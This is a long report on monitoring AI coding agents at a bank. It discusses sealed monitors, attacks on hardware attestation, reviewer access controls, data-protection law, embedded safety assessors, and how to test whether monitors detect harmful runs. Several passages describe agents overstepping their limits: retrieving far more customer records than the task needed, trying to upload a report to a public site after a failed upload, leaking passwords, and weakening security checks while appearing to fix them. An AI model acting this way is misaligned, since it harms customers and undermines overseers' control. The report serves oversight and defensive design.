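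#### A check that the customer can run

Phala's *Private Inference* describes attestation for customers of a commercial service. Before sending any text, the customer's software asks Phala's gateway, the machine that accepts requests, for a hardware report with a fresh random number. The software verifies the report on the customer's own machine, so the customer doesn't rely on Phala to check it. The encrypted connection ends inside the protected machine rather than at a load balancer (a server that distributes requests), so the equipment in between can't read the text. Phala also provides signed receipts.

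According to the page, the software checks for an approved release only if the customer has "pinned" one by giving it a list of acceptable fingerprints. A customer who skips this learns that a genuine protected machine is running some program, but not which one. The first check covers only the gateway. The model can run on another machine, so Phala lists verified connections to the models as a separate part of the service, and the customer needs evidence for both.

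### Speed and cost

The hardware protection slows large models only slightly. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues found in *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) that Nvidia's H100 chip processed text 4% to 8% more slowly with protection on. The slowdown shrank with longer inputs and more simultaneous requests. In 2024, researchers including some from Phala, which has a commercial interest in the result, reported a similar slowdown of less than 7% for typical requests and almost none for larger models and long inputs.

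The delay comes mainly from encrypting data as it moves between the processor and the graphics chip. Once a piece of text arrives, the model does a large amount of arithmetic on it, which runs at nearly full speed. This suits monitoring, where transcripts are long and answers are short. At the 8% figure, work that took 100 hours of chip time would take about 109.

Nvidia says its Blackwell chips, which are newer than the 2022 H100, run nearly as fast with protection on as with it off. However, the tests on the H100 used models with at most 70 billion parameters. The strongest monitors are probably much larger and spread over many chips, which may also have to encrypt the data they send one another. A bank should ask for measurements on the model it would use.

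Running the monitor takes staff time as well as chip time, because someone has to maintain the list of approved fingerprints and investigate failed checks. When the monitor crashes, the provider's engineers can't inspect its memory to find out why, so repairs may take longer than on an ordinary server.

### Attacks on the hardware

Attestation depends on signing keys inside the chips, and researchers have extracted some of them. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) built a device for less than $1,000, put it between a server's processor and its memory, and recorded the encrypted data passing through. The Intel and AMD chips they tested always encrypt the same content at the same address to the same value, so the researchers could use repeated values to work out secret keys, including ones that sign attestation reports.

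An attacker with such a key can forge a report for an unprotected machine. The bank's client would check the signature, find it valid and send the transcript. The researchers showed that their attack could also undermine Nvidia's protection for graphics chips, which relies partly on the processor. In *Battering RAM* (2025), De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues used a device that cost about $50 to attack chips that rely on an older type of memory.

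These attacks require physical access to a server and control over its software, so a remote hacker can't carry them out alone. Intel and AMD replied that they did not design the protection to withstand physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it had no plans for a fix. Nvidia pointed to physical security as a way to reduce the risk. The chipmakers' position is consistent as engineering, but it is awkward for the bank because the company that the technology is supposed to keep out also owns the building and employs the technicians.

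An attacker might not need to enter that building, because it could buy its own server, extract the signing key at leisure, and pose as part of the service. The client can prevent this by accepting only machines on a list that the data centre's owner has confirmed. Anonymous requests also help, because they stop an attacker from steering the bank's traffic to a machine it has compromised. If a service spreads the bank's 10,000 weekly runs at random over 500 servers, one compromised server receives about 20 of them.

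Other attacks infer secrets from side channels, such as timing, power use or patterns of memory access. Some require only a program running on the same physical server. Chip makers usually respond with firmware updates, or with advice to write software whose timing doesn't depend on secrets. Attestation lets the client refuse a machine whose firmware is out of date.

Traffic between the bank and the machine can also leak information. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) shows that the size and timing of encrypted packets alone are often enough to tell whether a conversation with an AI model is about a chosen topic. Several AI companies responded by padding their answers with random text. Similarly, if a monitor spends longer on suspicious runs, anyone watching the network can guess which ones they are. To prevent this, the monitor could send all its answers at fixed times and at the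 same length.

These weaknesses mean a sealed monitor isn't equivalent to keeping the transcript in-house. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that users still have to trust the hardware's maker, outside network operators and the abuse monitoring itself, so the guarantee is weaker than that of end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and the recipient can read a message. But sealing the monitor still makes a transcript harder to access. An administrator could copy it from an ordinary server with a few commands, but would need to find a new flaw or tamper with the machine by hand to get it from a protected server with sound software.

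#### Sealing the provider's model inside the bank

The same hardware can also keep a proprietary model secret while it runs on somebody else's machines, which is largely what Red Hat's article is about. A provider could send the bank an encrypted copy of its strongest monitor and release the key only after attestation showed that the bank's server was running the approved software. The transcripts would never leave the bank, and the bank couldn't copy the monitor.

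Physical attacks are more serious for the provider here, because the bank's staff have physical access to the server and a stolen copy of a leading model would be worth far more than a thousand-dollar device. The provider might reasonably agree to run a mid-sized monitor this way but refuse to run its best one.

### Computing on encrypted text

Fully homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the chips. It lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result that only the key holder can decrypt. The monitor's operator would process the bank's transcript without being able to read it.

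Homomorphic encryption is far too slow for monitoring agents. *THOR* (Moon, Yoo and colleagues, 2024) took about ten minutes on one graphics chip to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million parameters. The office-task runs used earlier to estimate the bank's workload had a median of 27,800 tokens, or about 217 blocks of that size. At ten minutes per block, a run of that length would take about 36 hours. A system a hundred times faster would still need over 20 minutes. BERT-base is also thousands of times smaller than a large modern monitor and much too weak to judge an agent's conduct.

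Only the bank could decrypt the verdict, so the provider would also depend on the bank to pass on any alert. A program in a protected machine can send its signal to the provider directly.

### Whether privacy can improve oversight

Sai Deep Tetali leads the team at OpenAI that builds private infrastructure for its models. In the abstract of a talk, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that safety does not require broad visibility into users' data, because encryption, confidential computing and attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access. Tetali also argues that these technologies give firmer guarantees than a written policy because outsiders can audit them.

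A sealed monitor could catch more harmful runs than an ordinary hosted one because customers hold back what they are afraid to share. Suppose the bank lets an ordinary hosted monitor with 90% recall read only half of its runs. If harmful runs are spread evenly, the monitor catches 45% of them. A sealed monitor with only 80% recall would catch 80% if the bank let it read every run. The argument is weaker for a customer that already shares all its transcripts. That customer gains privacy but may lose some safety, because the provider's staff can no longer read the monitor's mistakes and learn from them.

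Tetali's abstract also names several difficulties, including appeals, incidents, software updates and trust boundaries. All of them would come up at the bank.

An appeal is hard to settle if the provider has only the monitor's signal. If the monitor reports the bank's authorised security test as an attack, the bank can send the transcript as evidence, but the provider can't tell whether the bank has edited it. A signed receipt would help if it included a fingerprint of the text the monitor read. The provider could then check the transcript against the fingerprint.

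After an incident, investigators usually want to search old records. If the provider discovers a new kind of attack in March, it can't check February's transcripts for that attack, because the protected machines deleted them. The bank could keep the transcripts in its own encrypted storage and let an attested program search them again, but this works only if the bank has kept them and agrees to the search.

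When the provider updates its monitor, the bank must choose between adopting the new version quickly and reviewing it first. If the provider improves the monitor on a Friday to catch an attack that is already spreading, the new version has a new fingerprint, and the bank's client refuses it. If the bank's review takes until Tuesday, its agents either stop work or run for four days under a monitor that misses the attack. If the client accepts new versions automatically, nobody at the bank has checked them. Splitting the software in two would ease this problem. The bank could review every change to a small program that controls what leaves, since that program should change rarely, and automatically accept any logged update to the monitor behind it.

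The hardware protects data only inside a trust boundary, which an agent crosses constantly. The model and the monitor may both run inside the boundary, but when the agent looks up a complaint in an outside ticketing service, that service receives the customer's name in readable form. The bank's own laptops are also outside the boundary, as is any employee who decrypts the monitor's explanation to find out what went wrong.

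## Deciding who may see agent activity

However the bank limits exposure, somebody eventually has to read a transcript. A sealed monitor's explanation is useless until an employee decrypts it, and somebody has to respond to a local monitor's alerts. The possible readers are developers, their managers, the bank's security team, the provider's staff, outside assessors and public authorities. They know different things, so they would notice different problems, and all of them could misuse what they read.

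Take again the agent that retrieves four thousand customers' records to fix a fault that affected only forty.

### Developers and their managers

The developer is most likely to notice at once, because they have read the support ticket and know that forty records would have been enough. They can also stop the agent immediately. Letting them read the transcript usually discloses little, since they set the task and work with the code every day. But if the bank connects its agents to the database through a shared account, a developer whose own login can't open customer records could read them in the transcript. The bank can prevent this by giving an agent no more access than the person using it has.

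The bank can't rely on developers alone, though. A developer who told the agent to copy the records won't report it, and an honest one may keep quiet about a mistake that would delay a release. Claude Code also stores its transcripts on the developer's machine, where the developer can delete them. The bank therefore needs a second copy that the developer can't change.

A manager knows whether anyone assigned the work, and may notice that a whole team has started approving commands without reading them. But managers are also the most tempted to use transcripts for other purposes, such as ranking their staff or finding out who has been complaining about them. They may also share the blame for an incident if they set a deadline that left no time for checks. Managers usually need only figures for the whole team and the findings of any investigation, not transcripts.

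### What transcripts reveal about employees

An agent's transcript also records how the person using it works. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two engineers who use the same agent on the same kind of bug. The senior engineer gets a fix accepted after two or three requests, while the junior averages nine and abandons three attempts. Their finished code might look much the same, but the transcripts show who planned the work, who gave the agent too much material and who kept retrying without adding anything new.

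The researchers want companies to use these records for coaching. Their prototype followed 51 sessions over 93 days, and the sessions averaged 107 turns, so even a few weeks of transcripts could describe a person's habits in detail. They propose these safeguards as defaults:

- Developers choose whether to take part, and can withdraw later.
- No reported figure covers a group so small that it identifies one person.
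- Developers receive coaching on their own work, while managers receive only group figures.
- The company limits how long it keeps raw transcripts.
- The company bans the use of these figures to rank individuals.

The study did not test how well these safeguards work. A minimum group size, for instance, can fail to conceal a new member's figure. If five developers average four failed attempts each, and the average rises to five when a sixth joins, the newcomer's figure is 6 × 5 − 5 × 4 = 10, assuming the others' figures haven't changed. The bank could avoid this by reporting only at fixed intervals and leaving out anyone who joined or left in between.

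Voluntary participation suits coaching but not security, because a dishonest developer would opt out. The bank could have its security monitor read every run and keep the results out of appraisals, while a separate coaching programme covers only volunteers. The two programmes need to store their transcripts separately, or managers will start asking the security team for individual transcripts.

Settings on commercial tools can also be misleading. DX's *Security and privacy* describes AI Code Insights, a product that measures how much of a company's code comes from agents. An administrator can choose "Nobody" as the audience for transcripts, but DX can still store and analyse them. A different setting removes the message text, though the tool still sends session and tool-use data. DX says the product doesn't measure hours worked, and it advises customers to look at team patterns rather than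 individual metrics. Yet the data includes each session's start time and the user's email address, so a determined manager could estimate somebody's working day.

If the bank has developers in Frankfurt and New York, it faces very different rules on monitoring them. In Frankfurt, the GDPR requires an employer to have a legal basis for monitoring, to tell staff what it collects and why, and usually to assess the risks in writing before it monitors them systematically. European regulators doubt that employees can freely consent, because it is hard to refuse an employer. The opt-in that Hou and colleagues propose is still a useful safeguard, but the bank would probably need another legal basis.

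In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), an employer had read an engineer's private messages on a work account. The European Court of Human Rights, whose rulings bind every EU country, found a violation because the Romanian courts had not properly checked whether he had advance notice of the monitoring, how intrusive it was, or whether the employer could have used a milder method. Under German law, a works council, which represents the staff, must also agree before an employer introduces technology capable of monitoring behaviour or performance.

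The EU AI Act treats AI that monitors and evaluates workers as high-risk. A monitor the bank bought to catch misbehaving agents could fall into this category if the bank used its scores to appraise developers. Since February 2025 the Act has also banned AI that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical and safety uses, so the bank shouldn't use its monitor to flag developers who seem angry.

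New York's rules are much lighter. Under a state law in effect since May 2022, a private employer that monitors staff's email, phone calls or internet use must give them written notice when it hires them, get their acknowledgement and post the notice where they can see it. Penalties start at $500 for a first violation and reach $3,000 for a third. The law doesn't mention AI agents, but its wording is probably broad enough to cover them. It doesn't require the employer to show that the monitoring is necessary. The simplest policy for the bank is to apply the Frankfurt rules in both offices, since colleagues in the two cities will often appear in the same transcript.

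### The security team and the provider's staff

The bank's security team can use the bank's other systems to check whether anyone downloaded the four thousand records afterwards, whether other agents used the same password, and whether the retrieval was part of an authorised test. It can also cancel the password. No other reader of the transcript has both this context and the power to act within minutes.

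Members of the security team could still look up a colleague's private complaint or a famous customer's payments. They also have a conflict of interest if they approved the agent's permissions, because an alert about excessive access would suggest that they had approved too much. The bank's internal auditors can check for this by reading a sample of closed alerts. Some transcripts should be off limits even to most of the security team. If an agent helps investigate suspected money laundering, for example, UK and US law forbid the bank from warning the customer, and a leak from the transcript could do that.

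The provider's staff can compare agent activity across many customers, so they may discover that a model update has made agents retrieve too much data, and correct the model. But they might also learn how the bank detects fraud while the provider is selling services to the bank's competitors. They also have a reason to grade an incident as minor when their own model caused it. Sending alerts to the customer first, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's newer arrangements do, reduces these problems. The bank can then send the provider a short excerpt of the agent's activity if the model seems to be at fault.

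### Public authorities, and the duty to keep records

A regulator can compare incidents across banks and require reluctant companies to answer questions, but it rarely needs standing access to transcripts to do so. If an agent emails forty customers' details to the wrong address, for example, the GDPR requires the bank to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of discovering the breach, unless harm is unlikely. The bank's report describes what happened and who was affected. If the authority doubts the report, it can ask for the transcript of that run.

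EU rules on banks' digital resilience go further. Since January 2025, they have required a bank's contracts for technology services that support its critical functions to give its supervisor rights to inspect and audit the supplier. These rights could extend to a company that monitors the bank's AI agents. Giving an authority a continuous feed of agent activity would create another large store of records that could be stolen, and officials could use records collected for AI safety to investigate something unrelated. An authority may also be reluctant to find fault with an AI company if its own government depends on that company's models. Written requests that name a particular run or incident limit these risks.

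EU law also places competing demands on how much data the bank keeps. The GDPR allows a company to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and to keep that data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and both the system's provider and the company using it must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

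The log-keeping duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and evaluating workers, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that assesses loan applicants would be high-risk, but one that only fixes bugs in payment software normally would not.

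The AI Act requires a log of events, not a full transcript, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. The log has to help people identify risks and follow how the system operates. For a loan agent, it might record the time, the model version, the type of each tool call, the decision and any human override, with a reference number in place of the applicant's name. The six-month minimum also does not apply where other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The bank could therefore delete most full transcripts after 30 days, keep the event log for six months or more, and keep a flagged transcript until it has settled the case. Banks must also keep these logs as part of their records under financial services law, which may require longer periods. Keeping a log longer also extends the time in which a court can order the bank to hand it over.

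Professional secrecy restricts who may read a record, whatever the rules on how long to keep it:

- **Law.** In Germany, lawyers and doctors can go to prison for revealing a client's or patient's secrets. Since 2017 the criminal code has let them share what is necessary with outside service providers, whom they must bind to secrecy. A law firm there could use an outside monitor on these terms, but it would have to justify sending whole case files.
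- **Banking.** English courts have recognised a bank's duty of confidence since *Tournier v National Provincial* in 1924. The main exceptions are legal compulsion, a duty to the public, the bank's own interests and the customer's consent. Switzerland punishes deliberate breaches of banking secrecy with up to three years in prison.
- **Medicine.** US health privacy rules, known as HIPAA, generally limit access to the minimum necessary for the task, and require a contract with any outside company that handles patient records for a hospital. A hospital's reviewer who is checking whether an agent deleted an appointment shouldn't be able to open the patient's diagnosis.

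### Letting outside assessors in

An assessor's main job is to find out whether the monitoring works. It might discover that the bank's monitor passed the run with four thousand records because of a weakness that would let other runs through. It could also check the detection figures that GovAI wants companies to report. But an assessor learns where the bank's defences are weak, and it may be lenient with a client it hopes will hire it again.

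AI companies face the same problem when they admit outsiders. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model come too late to catch problems that arise while the developer is using it internally, so assessors have to work inside the company.

OpenAI's embedded assessments, announced on 16 November 2026, show one way to decide who may see agent activity. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms.

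| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour and some staff |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to find and correct faults | The models' internal workings |
| METR | Misconduct during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records |
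| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A few models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, and transcripts of earlier runs |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot in which a team of six from Apollo works at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions for a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce's staff work on site, on devices that OpenAI provides. OpenAI approves each staff member after screening for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. The assessors can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

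Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees it before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research agreed that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo's staff learn something in conversation with an OpenAI employee, they can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers that.

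OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This is reasonable for a flaw that an attacker could use, provided the delay has a fixed end. Without one, a company could postpone an embarrassing report by delaying the repair.

Transluce takes a dispute first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee receives the full, unredacted report, so at least one body with authority over OpenAI can read the evidence withheld from the public. The committee is part of OpenAI's governance, although Transluce describes it as independent, and the published terms provide no outside arbitrator.

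The assessors' independence varies. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The arrangement may make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public less of a check on the company. OpenAI's published protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which at least make such ties easier to judge.

Many researchers think the access is too narrow. In September Sam Altman promised assessors "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee outside Apollo's approved list contacts its assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI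 before any substantive conversation. That rule might well keep an employee with a complaint about OpenAI silent. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If so, Apollo can't determine whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert OpenAI's controls during internal use, one of the claims Apollo set out to test. Confidentiality doesn't fully explain such a limit. A company can let assessors read widely on site and still strictly control what they take away or publish, and OpenAI restricted both.

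Evaluators can help readers judge redactions simply by stating whether the missing material was important to their conclusions. METR did this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers an earlier pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models and their raw reasoning. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment about passages they can't see.

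The bank could use similar terms for an assessor of its own monitoring. The assessor would read transcripts in a room at the bank, on the bank's computers, and take away only notes and statistics that had been checked for customer data. The bank could ask for corrections but not for a more favorable verdict, and the full report would go to both the head of security and the board's audit committee. OpenAI's example is less helpful for protecting customers' privacy, because its first assessments concentrate on training and internal use, while a bank's assessor would be reading about people who never agreed to take part.

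### Controlling the people who look

A rule that only authorised staff may open transcripts is weak if forty people are authorised and nobody checks what they open. The bank can make the rule credible by limiting what each reviewer can do alone.

Access to agent activity should begin with narrow roles. The person who handles alerts sees the alert and the few steps around the flagged action, with customers' names hidden. If an agent is flagged for retrieving four thousand records, for example, the database query and the number of rows returned would probably be enough to assess the alert. Only an investigator can open the full transcript, and only for an assigned case. The people who grant access shouldn't be able to read transcripts, or they could quietly approve their own requests.

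The bank can also require a second person's approval to open a full transcript. Suppose it has twelve investigators, each with an independent 1% chance in any year of wanting to misuse a transcript. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%. The chance that at least two do, and so could approve each other's requests, is about 0.6%. The benefit is smaller if a boss can pressure a subordinate into approving, so the second person should come from another department. Approvers also get tired, just as developers do when an agent keeps asking for permission. With about a hundred false alarms a week, the bank should require approval only for full transcripts and let reviewers close most alerts from the excerpt.

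Access should expire automatically, perhaps after four hours, because people forget to give it up. The reviewer reads the transcript in a viewer that blocks downloads and displays their name across the page. Someone could still photograph the screen, but the name makes a leaked photograph easier to trace. In an emergency, such as a stolen key at three in the morning, one investigator may have to act alone. The system can allow this if it alerts a second person immediately and requires a written explanation the next day.

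All of this depends on a log of who opened what, when and why, which the reviewers can't alter. One way to build it is to give each entry a fingerprint calculated from its own text and the previous entry's fingerprint:

fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(text of entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

If a reviewer changes entry 50, the fingerprints of that entry and every later one change. A reviewer who controlled the whole log could recalculate them all, so the bank should send the latest fingerprint to its external auditor every day. The auditor learns nothing about the customers but can detect any later rewriting. The log should contain only transcript numbers, reviewers' names, times and reasons, so that the bank can delete a customer's data from the transcripts without changing any fingerprints.

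Somebody also has to read the access log. An auditor might look for reviewers who open runs nobody flagged, or who repeatedly open the same colleague's work. The log itself needs protection because it shows whom the bank has been investigating.

### Runs that cross organisations

These controls depend on the bank having the whole record. Suppose its agent asks an agent at a payment processor to "reverse the duplicates for these forty standing orders", and the processor's agent cancels all forty orders. The bank's log contains a correct request and a reply that the work is done, while the processor's log contains an authorised request and a successful cancellation. The mistake is apparent only to someone who compares the two logs.

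*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) provides a framework for such cases that sorts deployments by how much shared governance binds the agents. Gradient Institute wrote the paper for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and the country's AI Safety Institute published it in August 2026.

| Governance | Who controls the agents | Who can read the record |
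|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation | That organisation, though it may have to piece the record together from several agents |
| Federated | Several organisations under agreed rules | Each has its own part, plus whatever the rules require the others to share |
| Open | Anyone, with no common authority | Each has only its own part |

A company can end up in the open category without noticing. The bank may have built its support chatbot for human customers, but if a customer sends an AI agent to argue about a refund, the bank is dealing with an agent it doesn't govern and whose records it can't see.

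Much of the remedy under agreed rules is to make hand-offs easier to check. The framework recommends messages with fixed fields instead of free text. If the bank's message had included "action: refund duplicate payment" and "standing order: keep active", the processor's agent would have been less likely to misread it. Agents can also confirm the terms with each other before committing to a transaction, and a clearance period gives people time to cancel.

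Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer who lowers a purchasing agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The seller's records would show an ordinary sale, and only the buyer's would contain the change.

The framework also recommends replacing customer data with placeholders and restoring only the values that the recipient is allowed to have. The payment processor would get the account numbers it needs but not the support complaint. The participants should also agree in advance on how to handle a data leak, because the bank can't retrieve data once it has sent it to another company's systems.

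The bank and the processor could give every joint task a shared reference number and exchange fingerprints of their logs each day. In a later investigation, each could reveal only the entries for the disputed task, and the other could check that nobody had edited them. The software must add a secret random value to each entry before calculating its fingerprint. Otherwise, the processor could recover an eight-digit account number by trying all 100 million possibilities, which takes a computer minutes at most.

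Shared numbers don't help if the records conflict, which can happen even on one developer's machine. In a test by Hou and colleagues, a gateway routed 60 Claude Code requests to MiniMax-M2.7 instead of Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gateway's records showed the model that had handled the requests, but Claude Code's transcript listed Claude Sonnet 4.6, so an investigator with only the transcript would have blamed the wrong model.

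Some harm is visible only in data from many organisations. The bank may have a complete record of its own agents' activity and still not know that they are part of a wider pattern, such as hundreds of companies' agents overloading the same service. Reid and colleagues call this a population-scale monitoring gap. They recommend mandatory incident reports between participants and shared monitoring that combines data from all of them.

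A shared monitor would hold records from every participant, and no single customer could supervise it, so it could easily become more intrusive than anyone else with access to the records. It should therefore collect counts and categories where those are enough, and text only when an incident requires it. Competing banks would also need legal advice before sharing anything about prices or customers, since competition law limits such exchanges.

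In open environments, the bank has no agreement to rely on. Reid and colleagues advise companies to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile, and one option they describe is restricting what a company's own agents can do. The bank can keep an exact copy of every message its agent sent and received, but it can't make a stranger hand over their records. It should therefore let its agents take only actions that it could explain and put right using its own records alone.

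## Choosing an arrangement and testing it

Suppose the bank now has 400 developers, whose agents make 20,000 runs a week, twice as many as in the earlier examples. No single arrangement suits all this work, so the bank sorts its repositories into three classes and chooses an arrangement for each.

| | Public | Internal | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Open-source libraries that the bank publishes | Ordinary business software with invented test data | Payment systems, fraud checks, customer records and legal files |
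| Runs a week | 3,000 | 14,000 | 3,000 |
| What the bank sends out for monitoring | Whole transcripts, after a scan for keys and passwords | Runs that a local monitor flags, with placeholders for names and credentials | Nothing |
| Where a monitor reads it | On the provider's servers | On the bank's servers, then on the provider's if flagged | On a bank server that the agent can't reach |
| How long full transcripts last | 30 days | 30 days, in a customer-held log | 14 days, in a separate store |
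| Who receives alerts | The library's maintainer and the security team | The security team; the provider gets a safety signal | Four named investigators |

Public code contains little that needs protecting, so the bank uses the best monitor it can get. The exception is a fix for an unannounced security flaw, which belongs in the restricted class until the fix is released.

For internal code, the bank sets its local monitor to pass on about a tenth of the runs. The hosted monitor then reads 1,400 runs a week instead of 14,000 and dismisses most of the false alarms before a person opens them.

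A local monitor is not enough for restricted work, because the provider would still receive the fraud checks if the agent's model ran on its servers. The bank therefore also runs an open-weight agent on its own machines. This agent is less capable, but the bank can use activation probes on it. The bank deletes restricted transcripts sooner because they would do the most harm if stolen. It may then miss a pattern that takes a month to emerge, though keeping an event log without the text for six months would preserve some of the evidence.

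A run's confidentiality class has to depend on the data the agent might open. The standing-order fix began as a code change, but its transcript ended up containing forty customers' payments. The bank therefore assigns each run, before it starts, the strictest class of anything its agent's account can open.

### Giving the agent less to misuse

In May 2026 the cyber security agencies of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published joint guidance on agents. TechInformed reports that the guidance lists excessive privilege among its five areas of risk. According to Doolpa's *CISA, NSA and Five Eyes Allies Release First Joint Agentic AI Security*, the guidance recommends giving each agent the smallest set of tools and data it needs. This reduces both the possible harm and what a monitor has to look for.

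Suppose 6,000 of the bank's weekly runs can open the live customer database only because the agents share one account. The bank moves most of these runs to a test copy with invented customers. The 400 that need live data get an account that returns at most 100 rows. The monitor now has to assess the use of customer records in 400 runs instead of 6,000. Under the new limit, the agent that retrieved 4,000 records could have retrieved only 100.

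Live credentials should stay off the agent's machine. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the machine's variables and leaked working passwords. If a proxy handles the database sign-in, a similar search finds no database password to leak.

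The bank can also block destinations. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site before the classifier stopped it. The bank could block such uploads without a classifier by allowing network connections only to a short list of addresses. But one address can host both public and private repositories, so the bank also needs to check where each upload would go.

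A person should approve actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting records or changing a live system. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends putting this control in ordinary software outside the model. The software authorises each proposed action, denies it, or saves the run and waits for approval, and records every decision. After a denial, the agent must not try to get the same result through another tool. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) gives similar advice for agents that control laboratory instruments, and recommends logging any operator's decision to override the controls.

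Approval works only if people rarely have to give it. At 31 steps a run, approving every step would take 620,000 decisions a week, or 1,550 for each developer. If one run in fifty contains a single irreversible action, approving only those actions would take 400 decisions a week, or one for each developer.

### What limits can't replace

Requiring approval gives weak protection if the approver isn't paying attention, even when requests are rare. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Developers at the bank might do better, because the testers weren't working on their own code. Anthropic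 also had a stake in the result, since it was comparing people with its own product.

Independent research also suggests that attention to permission requests fades. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% approved by default, and 34% had become less careful over time.

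Letting users write rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day that included seven actions nobody had requested. The share of these actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower among people who wrote their own rules than among people who decided on each action separately (95% interval 8 to 32 points). The rule writers set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and they approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in their group. The bank should therefore set a few firm prohibitions itself, such as never sending customer data outside the bank, and leave fewer decisions to a tired developer.

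Limits also do little to prevent harm that an agent can do with the access it needs. An agent that may edit the fraud checks can weaken them. It can also read the £4,800 threshold for its task and later mention it in an internal ticket that outside contractors can open. Reading the threshold and writing the ticket are both permitted, and the harm comes from combining them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues that controls built to stop data crossing a boundary do not govern sequences of actions. The bank still needs a monitor to compare what the agent did with what somebody asked it to do.

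### Testing detection

The bank can run the same transcripts through four arrangements to compare them: a hosted monitor with the full text, a hosted monitor with redacted text, a local monitor, and a local monitor that escalates to a hosted one. Two of these send every transcript outside, so the bank can't use real restricted runs. Instead, it copies several repositories, replaces the customers, passwords and fraud thresholds with invented ones, and has its agents do ordinary work in the copies until it has 2,000 harmless transcripts.

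Testers then write 200 harmful ones, with 50 of each of these kinds:

- sending data to the wrong place
- opening more records than the task needs
- destroying something
- weakening a security check while appearing to fix it

Some transcripts should depend on a detail that redaction might remove, like the two similar email addresses in the message to the auditors. The transcripts should also differ from one another, because two hundred variations on ten ideas provide little more evidence than ten transcripts.

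The comparison is fair only if each arrangement produces about the same number of false alarms, because any monitor can catch more by flagging more. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) sets the monitor's threshold so that it flags 5% of harmless runs. That rate would give the bank about 1,000 false alarms a week, so the bank uses 1%. It sets the thresholds on a separate batch of harmless runs, because tuning them on the test runs would make the results look better than they should.

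The test needs many harmless transcripts to measure such a low rate. If a monitor flags 20 of the 2,000, the true rate is probably between 0.6% and 1.5%, or 120 to 310 false alarms a week. With only 200 harmless transcripts, the bank would expect two false alarms and couldn't reliably tell a rate of 1% from one of 3%.

Suppose the hosted monitor catches 180 of the 200 harmful transcripts with the full text and 150 with the redacted text. Its recall falls from 90% to 75%, a difference of 15 points. If the two results came from independent samples, the standard error (a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance) would be:

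√(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 200 + 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 200) ≈ 3.7 points

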